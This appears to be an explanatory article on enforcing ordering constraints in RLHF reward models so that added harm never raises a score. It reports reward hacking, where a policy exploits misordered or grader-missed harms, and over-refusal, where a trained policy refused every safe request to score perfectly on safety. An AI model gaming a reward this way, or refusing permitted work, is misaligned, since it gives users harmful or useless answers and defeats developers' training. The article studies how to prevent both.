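# Enforcing monotonic and ordering constraints on learned reward models

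## Reward models, features and what it means to keep scores in order

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train a language model towards responses that people prefer, or to pick the best of several candidates. The reward model is fitted to human comparisons of responses, and the usual fitting procedure doesn't prevent it from scoring a more harmful response above a less harmful one that is otherwise the same. An ordering constraint prevents this. It is a type of shape constraint, which restricts the form of a fitted function, for example by requiring that it never decrease in a given input, while the data determine the exact values. Statisticians worked with shape constraints long before language models existed, so much of the theory was developed for other kinds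 of data, such as admissions records.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual reward model is a language model with one part changed. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, engineers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final hidden state (the list of numbers in which the network encodes the text) into one score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability of preference:

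$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley–Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair in the right order with a gap of 3 costs about 0.05. The same gap in the wrong order costs about 3.05.

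The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to the policy, the language model that developers train to obtain high reward. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the standard training objective. A score of 4 for an answer about cooking and a score of 2 for an answer about medicine therefore give no information about which answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. An ordering constraint on a reward model should therefore apply to responses to the same prompt. Such a constraint fits the Bradley–Terry model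 well, because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount does not change their order.

The loss has no term for harm. It trains the model to order the pairs in the data set correctly, and each label records which response won but not why. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. With the text as the only input, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Noisy labels explain part of that shortfall. Still, when a model orders human-labelled pairs this unreliably, there is little reason to trust how it orders unlabelled ones.

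### Features and graders

Ordering scores by harm requires a quantity that represents harm. A feature is a property of a response that is measured and used to compute its score, and a grader is the model or person that measures it. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage reward model. The first stage predicts ten named concepts from the text, including helpfulness, correctness and safety, with labels supplied by GPT-4o. The second stage multiplies each concept score $c_k$ by a weight that depends on the prompt and adds the results, so that $r = \sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k$. The weights as defined can be positive or negative, so for some prompts the reward could fall as safety rises. Requiring the safety weight to be nonnegative would prevent this, and the constraint could be applied directly in the second stage.

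Rubrics are a simpler case. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A second language model grades the response, and the reward is the weighted average of the criteria it meets. As long as the weights are positive, meeting one more criterion can never lower the reward, so this model already keeps its scores in order with respect to its own criteria. But a criterion may not count for as much as its designer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even under equal weights, a criterion's influence depends on how much its score rises when a response satisfies it, which varies from one criterion to the next.

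### An example with helpfulness and two kinds of harm

Suppose graders rate the helpfulness $h$ of each response from 0 to 10 and count its mild harmful elements, $m$, and its severe ones, $s$. If a user wants a neighbour's dog to stop barking at night, an insult aimed at the neighbour might count as mild, and advice to poison the dog as severe. The reward $R(h,m,s)$ should rise with $h$ and fall with $m$ and $s$.

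Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, state the condition exactly. A function $f(x,z)$ is monotone in the feature $z$ if

$$f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x,z) \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0 \text{ and every choice of } x \text{ and } z$$

where $x$ here stands for all the other features. For a smooth function this means that the slope in $z$ is never negative. For harm the inequality turns round: $R(h,m,s+1) \le R(h,m,s)$. Two details matter in practice. The other features stay fixed, which is the "all else equal" of the informal version, so the condition is silent about a response that gains a severe element and becomes more helpful at the same time. And equality is enough: a reward that ignores $s$ altogether passes. The strict version, with $>$ in place of $\ge$, excludes that. (*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same word for a different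 property, namely that training on a preference for one response over another raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other.)

Here are four responses to one prompt, with two possible rewards for each.

| Response | $h$ | $m$ | $s$ | $h - m - 5s$ | $h - 2m - s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

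The three requirements on $h$, $m$ and $s$ constrain three of the six pairs. A must not score below B, which has an extra mild element, or below C, which has an extra severe one. D must not score below C, because D is more helpful and equally harmful. Both rewards in the table satisfy these constraints.

They order the other pairs differently. D is more helpful than A and B but contains a severe element, so the requirements don't determine its order relative to either. B and C are equally helpful, but B has a single mild element and C has a single severe one. Most people would want B above C, yet the reward $h - 2m - s$ puts C first without breaking any requirement so far. Ruling this out takes a further condition that compares the two kinds of harm. Weak pairwise monotonicity compares them when both start from the same amount, and strong pairwise monotonicity compares them from any amounts.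 For A and D, one could adopt lexical priority for severe harm, under which a difference in $s$ decides the order regardless of helpfulness. Otherwise, the rate of exchange between helpfulness and severe harm has to be learned from the data.

Mathematicians call such a rule a partial order. It may leave some pairs unranked, but if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as E, then A ranks at least as high as E. In the example, one response ranks at least as high as another when its $h$ is at least as large and its $m$ and $s$ are no larger.

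Both rewards in the table are additive models, in which the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. An additive model is monotone exactly when every one of its parts is, which makes the constraint easy to write down. Additivity also means that a severe element lowers the score by the same amount at every level of helpfulness. In a model with an interaction, one feature can change the effect of another. For example, under $R = h/(1+s) - m$, the first severe element lowers the score by 3 points when $h = 6$ and by 4.5 points when $h = 9$. This reward still never rises with $m$ or $s$ and never falls with $h$. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026), a study of how human and language-model evaluators turn ratings of single criteria into an overall rating, makes the general point that functions which never decrease in any criterion can contain any kind of interaction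 or threshold. A builder who wants only order therefore does not have to assume additivity.

### Three places to impose the order

An order can enter through the function that combines the measured features, through the training examples, or through the scores after training is over.

If the combining function gives the reward as $ah - bm - cs$, and the fitting procedure searches only among values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that are zero or positive, then no data set, however small or biased, can produce a model that scores an extra severe element as an improvement. This is a hard constraint, meaning that no fitted model can break it at any combination of feature values. Far more flexible functions allow the same guarantee. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a paper on neural networks for data that arrive over time, traces one design back to 1997.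 The design takes the maximum over minima of linear functions whose weights have a fixed sign, and it can approximate any monotone function of several inputs. Later versions constrain only some of the inputs.

A model can instead learn the order from training examples. *DIM* (2025) describes "monotonicity hints", an idea from 1996, in which the training loss discourages the network from reversing the required order on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to pair a response with a copy that has one severe element added, and to label the original as the chosen one in the Bradley–Terry loss. This works on a network whose only input is text, and it needs no grader during scoring. However, the constraint is soft, meaning that training encourages it but the fitted model may break it. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained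 Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that such penalties usually act only on the points in the data set, so the order is prone to fail on inputs unlike them. Neither paper concerns rewards for language models, but this problem is quite relevant there because training a policy tends to produce responses unlike those in the original data.

Another option is to correct the scores without changing the trained model. Wang and Gupta analyse projecting a trained function onto the monotone functions, which means replacing it with the closest monotone function. Suppose a model gives 2 to a response with $s = 0$ and 3 to one with $s = 1$, and that $h$ and $m are the same for both. This is a violation, a pair of inputs that the model scores in the wrong order. The closest scores that obey the order, by squared distance, are 2.5 and 2.5. The projection removes the violation but leaves a tie, and it cannot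 recover how much the severe element should have lowered the score.

### Why a hard guarantee needs measured features

A network that takes raw text has no separate input for severity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation of the prompt and response. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these numbers, and none of them is $s$. Forcing the score to rise with every one of them would gain an engineer nothing, because no single number has a known relation to harm. It is also impossible to add a threat to the text while holding the rest of the representation fixed.

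Giving the model a harm score along with the text does not solve the problem either. Oprea and Bâra did this in their second set of models, which take the text and four measured features: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. The best of these models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84, so the features help with accuracy. Forcing the weight on toxicity to be negative and dropping the terms in which text and features interact would make the reward fall as the toxicity score rises, for any fixed text. But the toxicity score is computed from the text, so two responses with different toxicity scores always differ in their text as well, and the text term can outweigh the penalty.

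The guarantee therefore holds only if the reward depends on the response solely through the measured features, or if any remaining term is equal for the two responses being compared. Even then, it ensures only that the reward will not rise when the grader reports one more severe element and the same $h$ and $m$. If the grader misses the advice to poison the dog, it reports $s = 0$, and the response gets the score of a harmless one without violating the constraint.

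### Why a rare wrong ordering matters

Ordinary models do break obvious orders, and an average over test pairs can hide it when the affected responses are rare. Training a policy can make them common. Rafailov and colleagues give the optimal policy under the standard objective as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the new policy close to it. Suppose one harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above all the others, which are level. With $\beta = 0.1$ its weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and it makes up roughly 69% of the optimal policy's output. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, though the direction is the same. *Real-Time Aligned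 Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had picked up a habit of scoring apologies highly; the policy exploited the pattern until training collapsed.

In the theoretical analysis by Zhang and colleagues, most of the harm from wrong orderings comes from errors among the highest-scoring responses. Swapping two bad responses changes little if both score low. A severe element that lifts a response to the top of the ranking is far more dangerous, because the policy can then score higher while its responses get worse. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern reward hacking.

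## Choosing the features and the orders to require

Before fitting an ordered reward model, a builder has to decide which orders to require and how to measure the features involved. Training data cannot settle the first question. Wang and Gupta argue that a model should enforce some social norms as monotonicity constraints, regardless of the patterns in the data. One example is "do not penalize good attributes", which means that a job applicant should never lose points for having more experience, all else equal. They call such rules deontological because they govern how the model may respond to an input. Most work on fairness in machine learning has instead set targets for outcomes, such as equal average scores for two groups.

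The matching rule for a reward model is that adding a harmful element to a response should never raise its score. A flexible model can break such a rule when the labels are biased. In Wang and Gupta's invented example of CV scores, the samples contain age discrimination, so the fitted curve falls for people with long careers. The model can also break the rule by fitting noise when the data is sparse. Even clean data can mislead it. If one large university gave every student a grade average of 2.7, that exact value would mostly indicate that a student went there, and the model's scores could dip or jump at 2.7.

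### A fault that accuracy does not reveal

Wang and Gupta tested the idea on records of 27,234 law students, predicting who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, a law-school admission test. They trained a two-layer neural network on 19,064 of the records. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, the network gave a higher score to a grade average of 2.7 than to one of 3.5. At a grade average of 2.5, it scored an LSAT result of 10 above a result of 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also gave some students lower scores for better results. Some combinations of grades and test scores were rare despite the large number of records, and the models may have overfitted there.

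The remedy was an additive model constrained so that increasing either input could never lower the score. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% for the network, a difference of about four students in a test set of roughly 5,400. Since 94.86% of the students in the data passed, predicting a pass for everyone would be about as accurate as any of these models. Accuracy therefore could not reveal the fault, and it doesn't show that the constraint improved prediction.

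These are admissions records, but the same holds for a reward model. If only 1% of its test pairs differ in severe harm, getting all of them wrong lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point.

The constraint can reduce test accuracy. In a second experiment, Wang and Gupta predicted defaults among 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card users and required that paying a bill earlier never count against anyone. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months overdue, and the unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind as safer than people two or three months behind. With 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy barely changed. Their explanation is plausible, but one random split can't confirm it. Where the labels are biased, a builder should expect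 some loss of test accuracy, because the constraint removes a pattern that the test labels share.

### Ordered scores can have disordered averages

A reward can satisfy an order when all else is equal but violate it on average. Take the reward $R = h - 5s$, with $h$ for helpfulness and $s$ for severe elements as before. Suppose a policy's harmless responses to some prompt are mostly curt refusals with $h = 2$, while its harmful ones are mostly detailed answers with $h = 10$.

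| | Reward at $h=2$ | Reward at $h=10$ | Share with $h=10$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | 2 | 10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| $s=1$ | −3 | 5 | 90% | 4.2 |

At either level of helpfulness, the severe element lowers the score by 5 points. Yet the harmful responses have the higher mean score, because far more of them are helpful. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Wang and Gupta show it with admissions scores and poverty levels.

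They also prove a limit on how far the averages can go wrong. Let $Z$ be the constrained feature and $X$ all the others, and let $f(x,j) \le f(x,k)$ for every $x$, so that value $j$ should score no higher than value $k$. Write $p_j$ and $p_k$ for the densities of $X$ in the two groups. If $f$ is never negative and $p_j(x) \le C\,p_k(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$E[f(X,Z) \mid Z=j] \;\le\; C \, E[f(X,Z) \mid Z=k]$$

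The group that should score lower can have the higher average, but it is at most $C$ times the other group's average, where $C$ is the largest factor by which any combination of the other features is more common in the first group than in the second. This holds because replacing $f(x,j)$ with $f(x,k)$ cannot lower the average, and then switching from the first group's distribution to the second's lowers it by at most a factor of $C$.

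The condition that $f$ is never negative is awkward for rewards. In the example, $C = 0.9/0.1 = 9$, and one reward is −3, so the bound applies only after adding 3 to every score. The means become 7.2 and 5.8, and the bound allows the first to reach 52.2. Adding another 1,000 to every score would leave all preferences unchanged and bring the ratio of the means close to 1. A bound on the difference suits rewards better, and the same two steps yield one:

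$$E[f \mid Z=j] - E[f \mid Z=k] \;\le\; (b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_j,p_k)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values of $f(x,k)$, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any set of feature values. In the example, $(b-a) \times \mathrm{TV} = (10-2) \times 0.8 = 6.4$. The actual gap of 1.4 is 6.4 minus the penalty of 5, so a penalty above 6.4 would have put the averages in order too.

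Training a policy compares individual responses, so the all-else-equal order is more relevant to a builder than the group averages, and a higher mean for harmful responses can be a false alarm. It is more dangerous when the averages look right but the order is violated. Wang and Gupta show that equal group averages are compatible with arbitrarily large violations of the order. Suppose the harmless responses score 8 at $h=2$ and 6 at $h=10$, the harmful ones score 0 and 9, and both levels of helpfulness are equally common. The harmless mean is 7 and the harmful mean is 4.5, which looks right, but the highest-scoring response is harmful.

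### Features that look monotone and are not

A monotonicity constraint applies at every combination of the other features, so one counterexample is enough to reject it. A counterexample is a response whose quality would change in the direction the constraint rules out if the feature increased and the other measured features stayed the same. Counterexamples are hard to find for severe harmful elements but easy to find for several features that people associate with good or safe answers.

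Length is one feature to constrain. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) lists length and style among the known distortions of reward models. Adding three paragraphs of repetition to a correct one-line answer makes it longer but no better. Refusals can also be too long. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that researchers at OpenAI used to score responses to safety-related prompts. For a request such as bomb-making instructions, the rules allow only a short apology and a statement of inability.

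More caution does not make a response better when the request is harmless. When Mu and colleagues first trained a policy with human safety comparisons, it got a perfect safety score by refusing every safe request in the evaluation. They traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad example. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in a reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which correctly ordered 99.3% of pairs where the right response was to refuse, but 13.6% where it was to answer.

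Whether an apology is welcome depends on the request. The OpenAI rules require one when the policy should refuse outright, but an apology adds nothing to a correct answer about baseball tactics. Advice to seek professional help is required when a user is in distress but undesired in a flat refusal. Even for a user in distress, the details of the advice matter. Some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

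| Feature | A response that more of it makes worse | A safer requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct short answer, padded with repetition | No order on length; measure helpfulness directly |
| Caution | An answer about baseball, turned into a refusal | Reward falls with harmful elements, and with refusal of a safe request |
| Apology | A recipe that opens with "I'm sorry" | Reward rises with an apology only where the policy should refuse |
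| Offensive words | A faithful translation of a historical text | Reward falls with disallowed content, judged in context |

Mu and colleagues use 21 yes-or-no statements about a response and sort requests into three types: those to refuse outright, decline with care, or answer. Only four of the statements count against a response in all three types: that it contains disallowed content, does not follow from the conversation, claims human feelings or experiences, or refers to a policy, law or ethical code. As worded, the last of these should not always count against a response, since a good answer to a question about tenancy law has to mention the law.

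Making a required order depend on the type of request suits reward models well, because they compare responses to the same prompt, so both responses share a request type. But it requires another classifier, which can be wrong. In Mu and colleagues' data, automatic labels of the request type agreed with human labels for 85% of the requests that should be answered, 90% of those that should be refused outright and 96% of those that should be declined with care. A wrong label can reverse the required order, for instance by rewarding an apology when the model should have answered.

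Leaving a feature unconstrained is also risky if it changes with a constrained one. Suppose the reward is $h - 5s + 0.1w$, where $w$ is the number of words. This reward is monotone in $s$, but if a severe element takes 60 words to write, adding it raises the reward by $-5 + 6 = 1$. The constraint doesn't forbid this because it applies only at fixed length. Wang and Gupta note that their method is completely effective only if all relevant features are identified and constrained. Here the simplest fix is to leave $w$ out of the reward.

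### Yes-or-no questions

Each order must then be defined on a numeric feature. Mu and colleagues split their policy into single statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", because they had observed that language models judge specific statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their grader answers yes or no to each statement, and the feature is the probability it gives to "yes". They add a fitted linear function of these probabilities to an ordinary reward.

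To check the graders, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand. Average accuracy rose with grader size, from 43.8% for the smallest, through 68.1% and 74.8%, to 93.6% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Graders have improved since 2024, so the differences between statements are now more useful than the averages.

| Statement | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
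| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| States inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

A larger grader was sometimes much worse than a smaller one on a given statement. The first row is also suspect because the accuracies of the two smaller graders add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one answered "yes" to nearly everything and the other "no". In that case, the grader with 92.5% accuracy would detect almost no harm. The law-school problem also affects this measurement, because accuracy hides the errors that matter when a feature is rare. A builder should separately measure the share of harmful elements the grader misses and how often it reports harm that isn't there.

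Grading errors affect how the combined reward ranks responses. Mu and colleagues measured how often it placed a flawed response above the ideal one. On requests that the policy should answer, the share fell from 32.7% with the smallest grader to 1.5% with the largest. On requests it should refuse outright, the share fell from 5.2% to 0.3%.

### Severity scales

Yes-or-no statements treat all disallowed content alike, whereas an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed distances between them, can distinguish it by severity. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade harm as negligible, low, moderate or high. On prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's o3 model were moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

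An ordering constraint specifies only the order of the levels. Nobody has to decide in advance whether "high" is twice or ten times as bad as "moderate", because the fitting procedure can set the size of each step as long as no step reverses the order.

The levels need clear definitions. Yuan and colleagues' scale combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and their brief descriptions of the levels overlap. A harm is negligible if its likelihood is extremely low, and it is high if the worst case is severe. A catastrophic but extremely unlikely harm fits both descriptions, so two graders could follow the text and place it at opposite ends of the scale. Recording severity and likelihood as separate features avoids this, and designers can then require the reward to fall as either one rises. A single level for the whole response also loses the number of elements, because a response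 with one moderate element may get the same grade as a response with four. Counting the elements at each level keeps that information.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household hazards for robots, tested whether people agree with an order of severity produced by language models. Two models rated each type of hazard from 1 to 10, and their rankings correlated at 0.94. The researchers averaged the ratings and divided them into four levels. They then showed three colleagues 30 pairs of hazards, each pair drawn from different levels. The majority agreed with the order in 28 pairs (93.3%), but with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 79% to 98%. GPT-5.2 judged all the pairs that crossed levels and agreed on 84%. These figures are probably optimistic for language-model responses, because a robot wiping a hot stove burner is a more concrete danger than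 most text, and the human judges came from the researchers' own organisation.

Jiang and colleagues tested orders on language-model data and found them less dependable. They asked a language model to rank the kinds of violation within a harm category by severity, and then to write guidelines that forbid only the worst kind, the worst two, and so on. A stricter guideline should flag everything that a more lenient one flags. But the rewritten guidelines often strayed from the instructions, and the share of unsafe conversations flagged did not rise steadily with strictness. The researchers therefore kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter one flags more than 95% of what the lenient one flags. Passing this test requires at least 59 conversations flagged by the lenient guideline, even if the stricter one flags them all. Of 100 surviving pairs inspected by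 hand, 85 had the intended order. A builder can use a similar test before imposing any order that a language model has proposed.

Labelled data for training a severity grader already exist. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) published the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, which has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three severity levels, from minor to severe.

Graders that work from different definitions disagree about individual responses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares several automatic safety judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It reports 0.66 for two dedicated safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs of judges. The judges mostly showed the same trends when their results were averaged over many samples. That is enough for comparing two language models, but a reward applies to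 one response at a time, where errors don't average out.

### Scores for several attributes

A third option is to rate each response on several attributes, such as respect for privacy or avoidance of toxic language, and to combine the ratings. This gives finer distinctions than a yes or no, but the graders vary in quality. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules. For each rule they computed the entropy of the ratings,

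$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is low when most ratings are the same and highest when all ratings are equally common. They compared it with how often the rule gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two data sets and −0.93 on the two combined.

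The ENCORE method weights each rule in proportion to $e^{-\mathcal{H}/2}$. It scored 88.5% on a set of safety comparisons, against 85.5% for equal weights. The weights are always positive, so a builder can use the method without giving up monotonicity, as with rubrics.

A rule that always gives 1 to the better response and 0 to the worse one has the highest entropy possible with two ratings, and it is never wrong. So high entropy doesn't mean a rule is close to random guessing, though Li and colleagues explain the correlation that way. They found the correlation with ten rules and one grader, and it held up when they tried a smaller Llama model and 20 rules.

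Low entropy doesn't prove that a grader's ratings are good, and it can mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose 1% of responses contain a severe element. A perfect yes-or-no grader has an entropy of 0.056 and an unnormalised weight of 0.97, while a broken grader that always reports "no harm" has an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice, but an accurate grader should give near-constant ratings when a harm is rare. Entropy can help identify rules that need rewriting. For severe harm, a hand-labelled sample with enough positive cases is a better basis for trusting a grader.

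### What a grading error does to an ordered score

Under the reward $h - 5s$, a harmless response with $h = 6$ should score 6, and a more helpful response with $h = 9$ that contains a severe element should score 4. If the grader misses the severe element, the harmful response scores 9 and wins by 3 points. Uncertainty can also make the harmful response win. When $s$ is a probability $p$, as in Mu and colleagues' features, the harmful response scores $9 - 5p$, so the grader must be more than 60% sure of the harm for the harmless response to score higher.

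Selection makes rare misses common. Suppose half of a policy's responses are like the harmless one and half like the harmful one, and the grader misses 5% of severe elements. Developers draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. With a perfect grader, they would almost always keep a harmless response. With this one, each draw has a 2.5% chance of being a harmful response whose severe element goes undetected, and such a response beats all the correctly graded ones. The chance of at least one among 16 is

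$$1 - 0.975^{16} \approx 33\%$$

With 64 draws it is about 80%. The reward function is perfectly monotone throughout.

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Using the higher of the two severity counts keeps the reward monotone in both, and if the misses were independent, it would cut the 33% to about 2%. But graders trained on similar data tend to miss the same phrasings, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Harmless responses will also lose points more often, because either grader can flag them by mistake.

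## Ordering two kinds of harm at equal amounts and at any amount

The reward $h - 2m - s$ falls with both kinds of harm but gives them the wrong relative weight. The counts are already correct, so a better grader would not help. Correcting the weight requires a condition that compares the two features.

Such a condition is easiest to state for the penalty $P(m,s)$, the amount that $m$ mild and $s$ severe elements subtract from the reward. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define a weak and a strong version. Their experiments use credit, criminal-justice and medical records, not language-model rewards.

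### The swap test and one-for-one replacement

Weak pairwise monotonicity compares the two kinds of harm from the same starting amount $a$. From there, adding $c$ severe elements must cost at least as much as adding $c$ mild ones:

$$P(a+c,\,a) \;\le\; P(a,\,a+c) \quad \text{for every } a \ge 0 \text{ and } c > 0$$

The condition compares two responses whose mild and severe counts are swapped. For any $a \ge b$, a response with $a$ severe and $b$ mild elements must receive at least as large a penalty as one with $b$ severe and $a$ mild. For example, the penalty for three severe elements and one mild must be at least as large as the penalty for one severe and three mild.

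Strong pairwise monotonicity drops the equal start:

$$P(m+c,\,s) \;\le\; P(m,\,s+c) \quad \text{for every } m,\ s \text{ and } c > 0$$

With whole-number counts, it is enough to check $c=1$, because mild elements can be replaced with severe ones one at a time. The strong condition therefore means that replacing one mild element with a severe one never lowers the penalty, whatever else the response contains. Setting $m = s$ gives the weak condition, so the strong condition implies it. The strong condition comes from *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020), where it is called monotonic dominance. For a smooth penalty, it means that at every point the slope in $s$ is at least as large as the slope in $m$, and neither slope is negative.

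The weak condition has no such shortcut when the features interact. It has to hold for every $c$ separately, so checking the slopes where the two counts are equal can miss a failure.

### How many orders each condition fixes

Suppose a response can contain zero to three elements of each kind of harm, and all responses are equally helpful. That gives 16 combinations and 120 pairs of different combinations. Counting the pairs whose order follows from each requirement shows how much that requirement constrains the ranking.

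| Requirement on the penalty | Pairs in a fixed order | A pair still open |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls as either count rises | 84 | One severe against one mild |
| Also passes the swap test | 99 | Two severe against one severe and one mild |
| Also satisfies the strong condition | 109 | One severe against two mild |
| Lexical priority for severe harm | 120 | None |

The swap test does not determine the order of the pair in the second row, because swapping the counts of a response with one element of each kind changes nothing. The strong condition does determine it. Together, the strong condition and monotonicity in each count mean that one response must be penalized at least as much as another if it has at least as many severe elements and at least as many harmful elements in total.

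In the last 11 pairs, one response has more severe elements but fewer elements overall. Lexical priority orders these pairs by the severe count alone, while strong monotonicity doesn't fix their order, so the data determines it. Strong monotonicity requires a severe element to add more to the penalty than a mild one, but it lets several mild elements outweigh one severe element. For example, the penalty $m + 5s$ satisfies the condition because a severe element adds 5 and a mild one adds 1, yet ten mild elements add 10, twice as much as one severe element.

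A builder can also choose something in between. Gupta and colleagues propose a scaled variant, which multiplies one of the two slopes by a chosen constant. With a constant of 10 it becomes

$$P(m+10,\,s) \;\le\; P(m,\,s+1)$$

so that one severe element costs at least as much as ten mild ones.

Lexical priority is hard to build into a score because each additional severe element has to add more to the penalty than all possible mild elements combined. If the grader stops counting mild elements at ten, the penalty $m + 11s$ meets this requirement, where $m$ and $s$ are the numbers of mild and severe elements. Without a cap on the count, the total penalty for mild harm has to stay below some limit, as in $s + 1 - 2^{-m}$. With that formula, the tenth mild element changes the reward by only about 0.001, so training would barely discourage it.

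If severity is a continuous quantity, such as a grader's probability, no single numerical score can represent lexical priority. Each level of severity would need its own interval of scores to distinguish different amounts of mild harm. Only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on a line, but a continuous scale has uncountably many levels. Lexical priority would also be unwise in this case, because a difference of 0.001 in the estimated probability of severe harm would outweigh any number of mild elements. Lexical priority of safety over helpfulness raises further issues, because it decides between responses that differ in usefulness.

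### A penalty that passes the swap test and still rewards severe harm

An additive penalty can have one curve for each kind of harm. Both curves in the first two columns flatten out, so each further element adds less to the penalty than the one before.

| Number of elements | Mild | Severe | Severe, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

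In an additive model, a penalty passes the swap test if each step of the severe curve is at least as large as the matching step of the mild curve. The severe steps are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and the mild steps are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so this penalty passes. But the total penalty is 2.5 for two severe elements and $2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0$ for one severe and one mild. If a response about the barking dog contains advice to poison it and an insult aimed at the neighbour, a policy could raise its reward by 0.5 by replacing the insult with a second method of poisoning.

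To see why, write the penalty as $p_m(m) + p_s(s)$. The strong condition becomes

$$p_m(m+1) - p_m(m) \;\le\; p_s(s+1) - p_s(s) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } s$$

The left side depends only on $m$ and the right side only on $s$, so the smallest severe step must be at least as large as the largest mild step. In the table, the smallest severe step is 0.2 and the largest mild step is 1.0.

The last column raises the severe steps to 2, 1 and 1, which just satisfies the condition. Two severe elements now have a total penalty of 3.0, the same as one severe and one mild element. The condition allows this tie, but a builder can avoid it by making every severe step larger than 1, for example with the values 0, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.2. Keeping the original severe curve would mean cutting every mild step to 0.2 or less, which would leave almost no penalty for a first insult.

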